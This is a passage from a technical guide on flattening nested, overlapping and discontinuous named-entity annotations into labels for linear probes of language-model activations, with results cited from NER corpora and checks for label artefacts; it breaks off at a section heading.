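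Deep nesting remains difficult even when a model starts from the innermost entities. On ACE 2005, recall for the log-sum-exp version was 80.1% at level 1, 70.8% at level 2, 53.0% at level 3, 14.6% at level 4, and zero at levels 5 and 6. The deepest levels contain so few entities that their recall figures are unreliable and barely affect the overall recall of 77.7%. Averaging a probe's results over all levels would also hide poor performance on deeply nested entities.

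Wang and colleagues' design also addresses a conflict between levels. One output layer might have to assign "University" the label ORG at level 2 and O at level 1. Their tagger divides the hidden state into one piece per level and stops using each piece after predicting a label from it. Separate linear probes avoid the conflict more simply, because each level has its own weights.

### Joined labels

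Straková and colleagues order the parts of a joined label by where their mentions start, with the earliest first. If two mentions start at the same token, the longer one comes first. Only tokens outside every mention are labelled O.

If all the spans are nested, this order puts the outermost span first and the innermost last, because a span that contains another starts earlier or, if they start together, is longer. The joined label is then one column of the depth table, read down from level 1 with the O labels left out. A program can convert between the rows and the joined labels without losing information.

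Straková and colleagues use BILOU labels, which extend BIO with L for the last token of a span and U for a span of one token. The number of distinct labels in the running example depends on the format:

| Token | IO | BIO | BILOU |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | ORG+ORG | B-ORG+B-ORG | B-ORG+B-ORG |
| of | ORG+ORG | I-ORG+I-ORG | I-ORG+I-ORG |
| New | ORG+ORG+GPE | I-ORG+I-ORG+B-GPE | I-ORG+I-ORG+B-GPE |
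| South | ORG+ORG+GPE | I-ORG+I-ORG+I-GPE | I-ORG+I-ORG+I-GPE |
| Wales | ORG+ORG+GPE | I-ORG+I-ORG+I-GPE | I-ORG+L-ORG+L-GPE |
| Press | ORG | I-ORG | L-ORG |
| **Distinct labels** | **3** | **5** | **6** |

To recover the spans, a program compares each token's joined label with the previous one. An I or L label continues the span at the same position if the type matches. At "Press", for example, the L-ORG in first position continues the publisher's span. This works because inner spans never end after their containers, so when a span ends, the spans containing it keep their positions.

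The number of possible classes grows quickly. With five entity types and up to four levels, there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 possible IO labels. Most never occur, and many of those that do will be rare. Four separate probes, one for each level, need only six classes each.

Straková and colleagues trained a second tagger that outputs the parts of the joined label one at a time. On ACE 2004 it reached 77.08% F1, versus 72.26% for the tagger that treats each combination as one class. On GENIA, which has less nesting, the difference was only 0.2 points. Adding features from a frozen BERT model narrowed the gap on ACE 2004 to about 2.9 points. The versions with BERT features are closer to probing, but the recurrent network trained on top of BERT can learn much more than a linear layer.

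### What a joined-label probe tests

To get "New" right, a joined-label probe has to identify two organisations and a place that all contain the token. If it outputs ORG+GPE, it has found the place and one of the organisations, but the answer counts as completely wrong. Accuracy on joined labels therefore depends on several facts, and a low score doesn't show which of them the probe missed.

In *A Benchmark of Nested Named Entity Recognition Approaches in Historical Structured Documents*, Tual, Abadie and colleagues (2023) trained taggers on entries from 19th-century Paris trade directories, which have two levels of entities. An address, for example, contains a street name and a number. When a token belonged to a professional award inside a description of a business, one joined-label tagger gave the correct combination 57.1% of the time. It labelled another 38.5% as a description with nothing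 inside and 4.4% as a description containing an activity. Splitting the predicted labels back into levels before scoring shows that the outer label was right for all of these tokens and that every error was at the inner level.

High scores can mislead too, because a linear probe can identify every combination even if no linear probe can identify the individual types. Suppose the activations have only two dimensions and each combination has its own point:

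| Label | Activation |
|---|---|
| ORG | (1, 1) |
| ORG+GPE | (−1, −1) |
| O | (1, −1) |
| GPE | (−1, 1) |

Using each point as the weight vector for its own class gives a perfect joined-label probe. At every point, the correct class scores 2 and the others score 0 or −2. But the two classes that include ORG are at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the other two, and a linear probe for "organisation" would fail on the same activations. Real activations have far more dimensions, which makes such an arrangement less likely, but a good joined-label score doesn't prove that each type is linearly readable on its own, and testing that requires a separate probe for each type.

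### One probe per level or one for all

Tual and colleagues compared one tagger per level with a single tagger that predicts joined labels. They also trained a joined-label tagger with a loss that penalises an error less if the predicted label is closely related to the correct one. The table gives F1 on clean text with IO labels. In the last column, an inner entity counts as correct only if the outer entity around it is also correct.

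| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Both levels together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tagger per level | 96.0% | 97.0% | 95.7% |
| Joined labels | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.2% |
| Joined labels with the adjusted loss | 95.8% | 96.9% | 96.2% |

The separate taggers were better at each level, and the joined labels were better at getting both levels right, but no difference was larger than half a point.

The separate taggers sometimes produced combinations that the annotation rules don't allow, such as an address inside a description. A joined-label tagger can't do this, because it can only output combinations from its training data. Tual and colleagues count this as an advantage for building a database, but it can be a disadvantage for probing. If no place occurs inside a person's name in the training data, a joined-label probe can't predict one, even if the activations represent both. Separate probes can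 output any combination, so the unusual combinations they produce provide some evidence about the activations.

Plank and colleagues found a much larger difference in Danish. They fine-tuned a multilingual BERT model with either one output layer per level or one output layer for merged labels. On news text, overall F1 was 80.09% with separate outputs and 77.09% with merged labels. On nested entities alone, F1 was 43.60% with separate outputs and 10.94% with merged labels. The Danish training data has only 235 second-level entities, and this test used only 36. But the gap was also large in German, which had 2,467 second-level entities for training. There, F1 on nested entities was 68.93% with separate outputs and 15.77% with merged labels.

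The difference between the two studies may come from how common each combination is. In the trade directories, most entries contain an address with a street name and a number, and only 11 joined IO labels cover the whole corpus. In the Danish and German data, fewer than one entity in ten is at the second level. Joining the levels divides those examples among different outer types, while a second-level probe could use all of them.

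Separate probes can't solve the problem if the inner type is rare. The directories contain 9,417 street names but only 76 geographic features, such as a warehouse mentioned in an address. On clean text, the separate taggers' F1 for these features was between 36.2% and 53.4%, depending on the training set-up, and was no better overall than the joined-label taggers'.

Plank and colleagues also tested a single output layer that accepts every label with a probability of at least 0.9. This method detected almost no nested entities. If the probabilities came from a softmax, that was unavoidable, because two labels for the same token could not both reach 0.9.

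### Labels from trees

Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues keep all the levels but avoid a separate class for every combination. They treat the annotation as a tree, with the sentence as the root and each entity as a branch inside the smallest entity that contains it. Each word's label combines the number of spans it shares with the next word (n), the type of the smallest of those spans (c) and the type of any one-word entity (u).

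They compare three ways to write n. The absolute version gives the number itself, and the relative version gives the change from the previous word. The dynamic version normally uses the change, but it switches to the absolute number when n drops by two or more and the new value is at most three. If the publisher's name comes at the start of a longer sentence, the labels are:

| Part of the label | University | of | New | South | Wales | Press |
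|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n, absolute | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| n, relative | +3 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| n, dynamic | +3 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 2 (absolute) | −1 |
| c | ORG | ORG | GPE | GPE | ORG | sentence |
| u | none | none | none | none | none | none |

The tagger predicts the three parts with three linear output layers. For GENIA, the absolute version needs 4 values of n, 12 of c and 13 of u, so the layers have 29 outputs in total instead of one for each of 624 combinations. NNE needs 7 values of n, 264 of c and 401 of u. The counts for c and u each exceed NNE's 114 entity types, probably because spans with several types still need combined labels.

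The label values in the training data cover at least 99.88% of the labels in the development and test data in each of the four corpora. With perfect predictions, the three versions of the scheme would recover every entity in GENIA and ACE 2005, all but one in NNE and all but eight in ACE 2004. The losses come from crossing spans and annotation errors.

Predicting the labels is harder. The table shows recall by depth for the dynamic version.

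| Corpus | Not nested in another entity | Nested once | Nested twice or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 2004 | 86.8% | 88.1% | 66.2% |
| NNE | 91.9% | 95.6% | 82.7% |
| GENIA | 76.3% | 42.9% | 0.0% |

In NNE, entities nested one level deep are easier to find than top-level entities. Many of the nested ones are numbers and units inside dates and amounts, which follow regular patterns.

Results on GENIA are much worse. The absolute version had the best overall F1, 76.6%, but its precision for entities nested once was only 44.4%. For deeper entities, its recall was 25.0%, and the relative version found none. GENIA has only about 140 of these deeper entities in total, so these scores depend on very few examples. It has more than 5,000 entities nested once, so a small test set doesn't explain the low scores for that group.

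Something about GENIA's inner entities seems to make them hard to predict, so the tree labels are probably not the main cause either. Shibuya and Hovy used a different method, which searches each entity it finds for further entities of the same type, and their recall on GENIA still fell from 77.9% at level 1 to 40.6% at level 2. On ACE 2005, it fell only from 76.1% to 71.7%.

Inconsistent annotation is one possible explanation for a low level-2 score. Alex and colleagues knew of no published figures for agreement between GENIA's annotators. In the Danish corpus, chance-corrected agreement on Reddit posts was 0.91 without nesting and 0.88 with it. If GENIA's annotators disagreed much more often about inner entities than about outer ones, a probe would score low at level 2 even if the activations represented the inner entities clearly.

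Researchers have used tree labels as probes, though for grammar, not entity names. *Parsing as Pretraining* (2020) trained a linear layer to predict the labels from frozen word vectors. In *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2023) extended the method to several languages and added a comparison with randomised model weights. They use the difference between the two scores to measure how much grammar the pretrained model encodes. The same set-up should be practical for nested names because entity trees are much shallower than grammatical ones. However, nested names are much rarer.

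For a probe, the absolute version of n is the easiest to interpret. It counts spans, so a probe for n tests whether the activations reflect nesting depth, and a probe for c tests whether they reflect the most local type. In the relative version, "of" and "South" both have the value 0 although their depths differ, so a probe for that value tests whether the depth has changed rather than the depth itself. The dynamic version gave the best F1 on ACE 2004, but it mixes depth and change in depth in one set of labels.

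All three versions also have a problem in left-to-right models, because each label describes a word and the one after it. The activation at "Wales" can't reflect whether "Press" comes next. A researcher could move each label one word to the right, so the probe predicts the relation between "Wales" and "Press" from the activation at "Press". This doesn't help at the start of the name, where n depends on much later words, as a count of starts does.

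## Spans that cross, coincide or have gaps

The outermost, innermost and depth rules depend on which of two overlapping spans contains the other. Sometimes neither does, because the two spans cover the same tokens or each has a token that the other lacks. A mention can also have a gap in the middle, so a single start and end don't describe it. Some of these cases are very rare in the standard corpora, but in some medical text they affect about a tenth of mentions.

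### Two types on the same span

GENIA's annotators marked "p21ras" as both DNA and protein. Alex and colleagues describe such cases as very rare in GENIA, but their own corpus of protein-interaction papers has many more, because its annotators also marked a protein as a drug or compound if it was clearly serving as a drug. The second most common nesting pattern in that corpus, with 1,269 cases, appears to be a protein with the same boundaries as a drug or compound.

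The Chilean medical corpus has the highest share of coinciding spans among the three corpora Rojas and colleagues studied. Their counts give 5,213 of 43,740 entities, or 11.9%, although they report 10.75% elsewhere in the paper. GermEval has four such entities, and their version of GENIA has none. That version still includes both the DNA and protein types, so an earlier processing step probably removed one of the labels on "p21ras". This can happen by accident if a program stores spans in a dictionary keyed by start and end, because the second type overwrites the first.

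If a container has to be strictly longer than the span inside it, both "p21ras" spans are outermost, innermost and at level 1, so the outermost, innermost and depth rules all need a tie-break. Type signals don't need one, because they keep both types. A joined label can also hold both types, but it needs a fixed order so that DNA+protein and protein+DNA don't become separate classes.

Each tie-break has a different effect on a probe:

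- **A fixed order of types** is easy to reproduce, but all the false negatives fall on the types that come later. If "abbreviation" comes before "disease" in the Chilean corpus, "HTN" (hypertension) becomes a negative example for "disease", and a probe may learn that abbreviated diseases are not diseases.
- **A random choice** spreads the false negatives over both types, but can give the same word different labels in different sentences.
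- **The name's most frequent type** keeps the usual reading. The baseline system in Kim and colleagues' JNLPBA paper settled ties this way when it looked up names in lists from the training data.
- **The probe's target type first** avoids false negatives for that type. It requires a new set of labels for each target, which amounts to using type signals.

Rojas and colleagues' results suggest that double labels are not especially hard to learn. Three of their taggers allowed only one type per span and scored zero on coinciding entities. The four that allowed several types scored 71.1% to 73.7% F1 on those entities, compared with 49.5% to 60.0% for nesting between different types.

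### Spans that cross

Suppose that in the invented name "Sydney Harbour Bridge Club", an annotator marks "Sydney Harbour Bridge" as a facility (FAC) and "Harbour Bridge Club" as an organisation.

| Scheme | Sydney | Harbour | Bridge | Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost span | FAC | undecided | undecided | ORG |
| Innermost span | FAC | undecided | undecided | ORG |
| Smallest covering span | FAC | undecided | undecided | ORG |
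| Type signal, FAC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Type signal, ORG | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Depth signal, level 1 | FAC | undecided | undecided | ORG |

Neither the facility "Sydney Harbour Bridge" nor the organisation "Harbour Bridge Club" contains the other, so both spans are outermost and both are innermost. They are also the same length, so the smallest-covering-span rule doesn't determine which label to use. The labels on "Harbour" and "Bridge" therefore depend on which span the program writes last. If it writes the organisation last, only "Sydney" keeps its facility label, and if it writes the facility last, only "Club" keeps its organisation label. A program could move one of the spans to a spare depth row, but the row number would no longer show depth.

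Tree-based labels can't represent both spans, because any two branches of a tree are either separate or nested. *Nested Named Entity Recognition as Latent Lexicalized Constituency Parsing* (2022) describes a tagger that, during training, gives a score of −∞ to any span that overlaps an annotated entity without nesting. If both spans in the example were in the training data, each would rule out the other, and no valid tree would remain. *A dynamic programming algorithm for span-based nested named-entity recognition in O(n^2)* (2022) excludes partial overlap from its definition of the nested task.

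Labels on the gaps between words have a less obvious problem. In *Labeling Gaps Between Words*, each label records whether a mention ends just before the gap, starts just after it or continues across it, which gives eight combinations. If both spans in the example were organisations, the three gaps inside the name would have these labels:

1. Between "Sydney" and "Harbour", one mention continues and another starts.
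2. Between "Harbour" and "Bridge", a mention continues.
3. Between "Bridge" and "Club", one mention ends and another continues.

The labels would be the same if the annotator had marked the whole name and, inside it, "Harbour Bridge". Muis and Lu's decoder resolves ambiguous cases as nested, so it would return those two spans, neither of which is in the annotation. Nested spans can also be ambiguous. *Neural Segmental Hypergraphs for Overlapping Mention Recognition* (2018) gives the example of "B C" inside "A B C D", where "A B C" would fit the same boundary marks.

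Crossing spans are extremely rare in the standard nested corpora. Muis and Lu found only one in their versions of ACE 2004, ACE 2005 and GENIA combined. With so few, a researcher can find them automatically and read each one, since some may be annotation mistakes. *The Million-Label NER* (2026) includes a suitable test, which its system uses to decide which predicted spans can stand together. Spans (s₁, e₁) and (s₂, e₂) overlap if

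max(s₁, s₂) ≤ min(e₁, e₂)

and they cross if they overlap and neither contains the other.

### Coordinated names

"CD2 and CD25 receptors" names two kinds of receptor, but the words "CD2" and "receptors" are not adjacent. In *GENIA corpus*, Kim, Ohta and colleagues (2003) explain that the annotators marked "CD2", "CD25" and "receptors" as pieces without a type, and gave the whole phrase the type "protein AND protein". Version 3.0 of GENIA has 1,583 such structures, which name 3,431 of its 93,293 terms (3.7%).

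The corpus comes with a tool that removes this markup and keeps only terms whose words are consecutive. From "B and T lymphocyte activation and mitogenesis", it keeps "T lymphocyte" and "T lymphocyte activation". "B" is then labeled O, although it is part of a cell type's name. The tool reduces the total to 91,569 terms, so about half of the terms in coordinated phrases are lost.

Other researchers have made different choices. The JNLPBA organisers kept "T- and B-lymphocyte" as one cell type. Alex and colleagues kept two protein spans in "human interleukin-2 and -4", the whole phrase and "human interleukin-2", and dropped "human interleukin-4" because its words are not consecutive. This looks like one protein nested inside another, although the longer phrase lists two proteins. Some of the same-type nesting in their version of GENIA is therefore coordination, and a probe for level 2 could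 label some of it correctly by detecting lists.

These choices also affect scoring. In the NCBI disease corpus, "colorectal adenomas and/or carcinoma" is a single entity. The tagger in *Biomedical named entity recognition using deep neural networks with contextual information* marked "colorectal adenomas" and "carcinoma" separately, which counted as an error.

In *Identifying non-elliptical entity mentions in a coordinated NP with ellipses*, Chae, Jung and colleagues (2014) used linguistic rules and a dictionary of entity names to recover many of the dropped names. Their system's F1 was 93.63% on GENIA but only 72.34% on CRAFT, another biomedical corpus, which they used to test it under realistic conditions.

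### Filling the gap, dropping the mention or labelling its own words

Many mentions with gaps come from coordination, but some don't. For example, the disorder in "left atrium is mildly dilated" is "left atrium dilated". Dai, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *An Effective Transition-based Model for Discontinuous NER*, studied three medical corpora in which about 10% of mentions have gaps. CADEC consists of patients' forum posts about their medicines, and ShARe 13 and ShARe 14 consist of clinical notes. Of the mentions with gaps, 88% in CADEC and about half in the ShARe corpora share words with another mention. In "muscle pain and fatigue", for instance, "muscle" belongs to both "muscle pain" and "muscle fatigue".

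There are three simple ways to turn such mentions into a yes-or-no signal:

| Treatment | left | atrium | is | mildly | dilated | muscle | pain | and | fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the gap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drop the mention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Label only its own words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Filling the gap in a discontinuous mention wrongly labels words such as "is" and "mildly" as part of the entity. In CADEC, discontinuous mentions average 3.5 words, excluding gaps, and the gaps average 3.3 words. In the ShARe corpora, the average gap is longer than the average mention. Up to half of the tokens in a filled span, or slightly more, are therefore labelled wrongly, though some gap words, such as "pain", are labelled correctly because they belong to another mention of the same type.

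Filling can also create overlaps that the annotation doesn't have. "Muscle pain" ends up inside the filled span "muscle pain and fatigue", so the outermost rule deletes it and the depth rule puts it at level 2. In a clinical note containing "blood in stomach and overlying lac" (laceration), annotators marked "blood in stomach" and "stomach … lac". Filling the gap in the second mention produces two spans that cross at "stomach".

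Dropping the mention instead turns words such as "dilated" and "fatigue" into false negatives. Labelling only the mention's own words avoids both problems and loses only the information about which words go together, so it is the best default for a probe that classifies single tokens.

"Left atrium" on its own is a body part, and it belongs to a disorder here only because "dilated" comes later. A left-to-right model processes "left atrium" without access to "dilated", which limits how accurately a probe can predict the disorder label there. The outermost label on "New South Wales" before "Police" is limited for the same reason.

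A tagger trained on gap-filled spans can score well overall while missing every discontinuous mention. Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary BIO tagger on data with the gaps filled and overlapping mentions merged, then tested it on the original annotation. It couldn't output discontinuous mentions, so its F1 on those was zero. Its F1 on all mentions in ShARe 14 was 76.5%, compared with 79.6% for the tagger they designed for discontinuous mentions.

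### Labels designed for gaps and overlaps

Some label schemes try to record how the pieces fit together. Muis and Lu describe one with seven labels in *Learning to Recognize Discontiguous Entities*. Besides B, I and O, it uses BH and IH for words that several mentions share, and BD and ID for the other words of discontinuous mentions. The clinical note above also says "laceration in distal esophagus", where the mention is "laceration … esophagus". The labels for these mentions come from four steps:

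1. Find each run of words that belongs to more than one mention. Label its first word BH and the rest IH. Here, "stomach" gets BH.
2. Find the remaining words of discontinuous mentions. Label the first word of each piece BD and the rest ID. "Laceration", "esophagus" and "lac" each get BD.
3. Label the remaining words of continuous mentions B or I. "Blood" gets B and "in" gets I.
4. Label everything else O.

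The labels don't show which pieces belong together, so "laceration" could go with "esophagus" or with "stomach". They also don't show whether a shared word is a mention by itself. In "Infarctions either water shed or embolic", annotators marked "Infarctions" alone as well as the two longer mentions, but the labels would be the same if they had marked only the longer ones.

Muis and Lu measured this ambiguity by converting the correct labels back into mentions for sentences with at least one discontinuous mention. Accepting every mention that fitted the labels gave 5,463 mentions, but the annotation has only 1,991. Looking for a minimal set of mentions that accounted for the labels worked much better, with 2.7% of the output wrong and 3.8% of the real mentions missing.

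Corro (2024), in *A Fast and Sound Tagging Method for Discontinuous Named-Entity Recognition*, removes the ambiguity with ten labels. Each group of overlapping mentions has two kinds of piece, X and Y. In "pain in arms and shoulders", "pain in" is an X, while "arms" and "shoulders" are Ys. Every X combines with every Y, so the labels can only be decoded as "pain in arms" and "pain in shoulders".

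However, every mention in a group needs both an X and a Y, so the scheme can't represent "Infarctions" alone alongside the longer mentions. Corro found 26 structures in CADEC that the scheme can't encode. In 16 of them, a mention has three pieces, like "muscle aches in elbows" in a phrase about muscle and joint aches in arms and elbows.

Like a linear probe, Corro's tagger has only one linear layer on top of a language model, but training also changed the language model. With one version of the labels, its F1 on discontinuous mentions ranged from 41.5% to 53.7% across the three corpora. Other recent systems, including *GapDNER* (2025), classify pairs of tokens, so their labels don't fit a probe that reads one token at a time.

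For most token probes, these schemes make the task harder without helping to answer the question. To label "muscle" as BH, a probe has to detect that two mentions share the word. The extra labels are useful for testing whether the activations represent that sharing.

### What to record

Corro's paper is a good example of how to report what a scheme leaves out. It gives the number of training sentences before and after removing those the scheme can't encode, and it leaves the test data unchanged. The removed sentences were 18 of 5,340 in CADEC and 76 of 8,508 in ShARe 13. Both are under 1% of the total, but they make up 6% and 16% of the sentences with discontinuous mentions, so both percentages are worth reporting.

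To let someone else reproduce a set of flattened labels, a researcher should record:

- the corpus release, any preprocessing, and the number of mentions before and after it
- the number of coinciding spans, the tie-break, and the random seed if the tie-break uses one
- the number of crossing pairs, and which span supplies the label for the tokens they share
- the treatment of coordinated names and of mentions with gaps, with the number filled, dropped or labelled by their own words
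- whether the same rules apply to the training and test data, with separate counts for each
- the number of dropped mentions of each entity type

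## Checking whether a probe's result comes from the flattening

Suppose a test set has 1,000 tokens in place names, and 200 of them are inside organisation names. Outermost labels mark only the other 800 as places. A perfect place detector marks all 1,000, so its scores against the outermost labels are:

- recall = 800 / 800 = 100%
- precision = 800 / 1,000 = 80%
- F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1) = 88.9%

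All 200 of the detector's apparent errors are errors in the labels. If a share q of the place tokens is hidden this way, a perfect detector's F1 is 2(1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 97.4% when 5% of the tokens are hidden and 66.7% when half are.

A probe can score above 88.9% in this example only by leaving some of the hidden place tokens unmarked. The table compares the perfect detector with one that ignores every place inside an organisation's name.

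| Detector | F1 against outermost labels | F1 against the full annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Marks every place token | 88.9% | 100% |
| Marks only places outside organisation names | 100% | 88.9% |

The choice of labels reverses the ranking, which matters when researchers compare layers or models. If a place probe's F1 rises from 89% at an early layer to 97% at a later one, the later layer may represent places better, or it may only make organisation names easier to recognise and exclude.

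Several checks can distinguish between these explanations. Most of them need the full nested annotation, at least for the test data. If a corpus has only flat labels, a researcher would have to annotate the inner names in a sample of the test set.

### Scoring nested tokens separately

The easiest check is to split the test tokens into groups and count how many the probe marks in each. The figures below are invented for illustration and describe a place probe trained on outermost labels.

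| Group of tokens | Tokens | Marked as place | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places outside organisation names | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Places inside organisation names | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Other tokens in organisation names | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| Ordinary words | 97,000 | 97 | 0.1% |

This probe has 347 false positives and an F1 of 79.7% against the outermost labels. But 150 of those false positives are real place tokens hidden by the flattening, and the probe's F1 against the full annotation is 86.4%. Its score against the outermost labels would be the same if it had marked 150 more ordinary words instead of those place tokens, so only the breakdown of false positives shows which kind of error it makes.

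If recall is similar in the two groups of place tokens, the missing F1 comes mostly from the labels. Much lower recall inside organisation names is harder to interpret, because training on outermost labels could have caused it.

The groups should come from the annotation, not from the probe's output. Zhu and colleagues group every possible span by whether it is inside an annotated entity. Their results on GENIA show that an overall score can hide a large change in one group. When they stopped treating nearly all spans inside entities as negative examples, F1 on those spans rose by about 31 points, but overall F1 fell from 77.3% to 76.6%. The model found many more inner names but also made enough new mistakes to lower overall precision.

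Some errors on nested tokens come from the annotation rules. On Zhu and colleagues' version of CoNLL 2003, which adds inner names, the same model reached only 16.6% F1 inside entities. They then deleted any person inside another person from its output, since the model often marked a surname within a full name, and changed any organisation inside another entity to a location. These corrections doubled F1 inside entities to 33.2%. Half of the final score therefore depended on conventions about surnames and team names, so it helps to read a sample of errors before drawing conclusions from them.

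The nested group is usually small, and its tokens aren't independent. The 200 hidden tokens might come from only 90 names, several of them repeats. Resampling whole documents instead of tokens gives a more realistic range for recall.

### Comparing scores for three kinds of token

A yes-or-no decision discards information. Training on outermost labels may push a hidden place token just below the threshold, although its score is still far higher than that of other words in organisation names. The probe's raw scores show this. The useful comparison is between three groups:

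- hidden place tokens, such as "New South Wales" in "University of New South Wales"
- free-standing place tokens, such as "New South Wales" in a sentence about moving there
- tokens in organisation names that contain no place, such as "Supreme Court"

| Scores of hidden place tokens | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Close to free-standing places, far above other organisation tokens | The probe detects the inner places, and the labels count this as error |
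| Between the two groups | The probe responds to the place, but the organisation around it lowers the score |
| Close to other organisation tokens | The probe treats them as parts of an organisation, because of either the labels or the activations |
| High, but other organisation tokens score high too | The probe may detect names in general |

AUC can summarise each comparison between two groups without a threshold.

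Both settings should use the same place names. Otherwise, a difference might arise because organisations tend to be named after large, familiar places. In a left-to-right model, words after the place can't affect its activations, so the hidden examples should also have part of the organisation's name before the place.

### Training a second probe on different labels

If hidden place tokens score like other organisation tokens, the cause could be the training labels or the activations. To find out, a researcher can train another probe on labels that include the inner places:

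1. Keep the model, layer, training documents, probe design and training settings the same.
2. Train one probe on outermost labels and another on the type signal for places.
3. Choose each probe's threshold on development data, using the full annotation.
4. Score both probes against the full annotation, separately for each group of tokens.

Scoring each probe against its own labels would defeat the purpose, since both could reach 100% while disagreeing about every hidden token.

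Suppose the outermost probe finds 20% of the hidden place tokens and the type-signal probe finds 85%. Both probes had the same activations, so the information was available and the outermost labels had trained the first probe to ignore it. If both find about 20%, the choice of labels probably isn't the problem. The activations may not distinguish the inner places in a form this kind of probe can use, or there may be too few training examples. If both find about 85%, the false negatives did little harm to training, although testing against the outermost labels would still understate the probe's score.

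Free-standing places have the same labels under both schemes, so the two probes should perform about equally well on them. A large difference there suggests a mistake in the conversion or too much random variation between training runs.

Gu's experiment on GENIA is a close precedent, because F1 on inner proteins more than doubled when training switched from outermost labels to a type signal. The gap on NEREL was much larger, but it came from a fine-tuned tagger.

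### Leaving doubtful tokens out of the loss

The type-signal probe sees examples of places inside organisation names, so it could learn a special rule for them. A third probe can test whether what it learns from free-standing places carries over. It uses outermost labels but skips the hidden place tokens during training:

loss = −Σ_i m_i log p(z_i | h_i)

Here m_i is 0 for a hidden place token and 1 for every other token. The probe still has "University", "Press" and "Supreme Court" as negative examples, but no label for "New South Wales" inside the publisher's name. The table shows how to combine the three results. "Low" and "high" refer to recall on hidden place tokens.

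| Outermost labels | Hidden tokens skipped | Type signal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | high | The labels caused the failure, and inner places look much like free-standing ones |
| low | low | high | Inner places are readable, but differently from free-standing ones |
| low | low | low | This kind of probe can't read inner places from this data |
| high | high | high | The flattening affected the score more than the probe |

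The second row has another possible explanation, since a type-signal probe can also gain recall by using evidence for organisations.

Li, Liu and Shi (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Unlabeled Entity Problem in Named Entity Recognition*, tested this kind of loss on token labels. They deleted random entities from the training annotations of CoNLL 2003 and OntoNotes, and trained taggers both with the resulting false negatives and with the deleted entities' tokens left out of the loss. Two rates separate the kinds of damage:

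- erosion = (f_full − f_skip) / f_full
- misguidance = (f_skip − f_flawed) / f_skip

The three values of f are the F1 scores with the full annotation, with the deleted entities skipped, and with the deleted entities treated as negatives. Erosion measures the drop in F1 from having fewer examples, and misguidance the drop from the wrong labels.

When 70% of the entities were deleted, the wrong labels lowered a fine-tuned BERT tagger's F1 by about 41% on CoNLL 2003 and 57% on OntoNotes. Having fewer examples lowered it much less. With 80% deleted, the loss from having fewer examples was about half as large for the BERT tagger as for a tagger without pretraining.

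Performance may drop more for a probe trained on flattened labels than it did for Li, Liu and Shi's taggers. They deleted entities at random, so the entities that remained were similar to the ones removed. Flattening deletes every inner name, which leaves no labelled examples of a place inside an organisation. They also updated the language model during training, while a probe leaves it unchanged.

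Without nested annotation, a researcher has to guess which tokens to skip. If the guess misses most of the inner names, as Rozhkov and Loukachevitch's name matching did on NEREL, a low score is weak evidence about the activations.

### Unseen names and control labels

A probe may recognise "Wales" as a place without using anything the model has computed about the sentence. An activation usually carries information about which word is at that position, and a probe can learn which words tend to name places. Such a probe would give hidden and free-standing places similar scores and pass the earlier checks.

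One test uses place names that don't appear in the training data. The data has to be split by name rather than just by document, because "New South Wales" can occur in documents on both sides of the split. Names that share a distinctive word, such as "Wales" and "New South Wales", should go on the same side. If recall on hidden place tokens is 85% for names seen in training but 40% for new ones, the probe relies heavily on remembered words. Names that aren't always places are useful too. A probe that marks "Washington" as a place in the name of a foundation honouring George Washington is probably responding to the word alone.

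Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a more general test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each distinct word a random label, used that label wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

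They tried this with part-of-speech labels, such as noun and verb, and activations from ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was little better at the real task but could memorise almost any labelling. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units barely changed its accuracy on the real task and cut its control accuracy to 80.6%.

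The control task can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which may explain the slightly higher accuracy there.

For type signals, the random label has to be a set of yes-or-no values. Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021) built such a control for grammatical features in seven languages in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*. They gave each word a random value for every feature, matching how often each feature occurs in the real data. Their linear probes did far better on the real features than on the random ones, especially at higher layers.

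The same construction works for entity types with a few adjustments. Because most tokens have a 0 for any given type, the comparison should use F1 instead of accuracy. The random draw can also assign "yes" to a common word like "the", which gives the control far more positive tokens than the real task. Averaging over several draws reduces this problem.

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* uses random word labels for parts of speech but not for entities, because it isn't obvious how to extend them to spans of several words. Instead, it trains the entity probe on the real model and on a copy with random weights, and reports the difference in F1. The real models scored higher at every layer in all six languages. Another option is to draw one random label for each complete name and give it to every token of that name wherever the name occurs.

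*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because giving each word a fixed random label removes all ambiguity. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control. The same applies to "Wales", whose outermost label is a place in one sentence and an organisation in another. A control task can therefore show that a probe can memorise words, but it can't test how the probe handles a label that changes with context.

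*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. The control score therefore depends on both the activations and the probe, so subtracting it doesn't isolate either. The method is still standard, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probes. For nested names, a test on unseen names is easier to interpret, and control labels and a random model can provide additional evidence.

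### ToMMeR, a probe for spans

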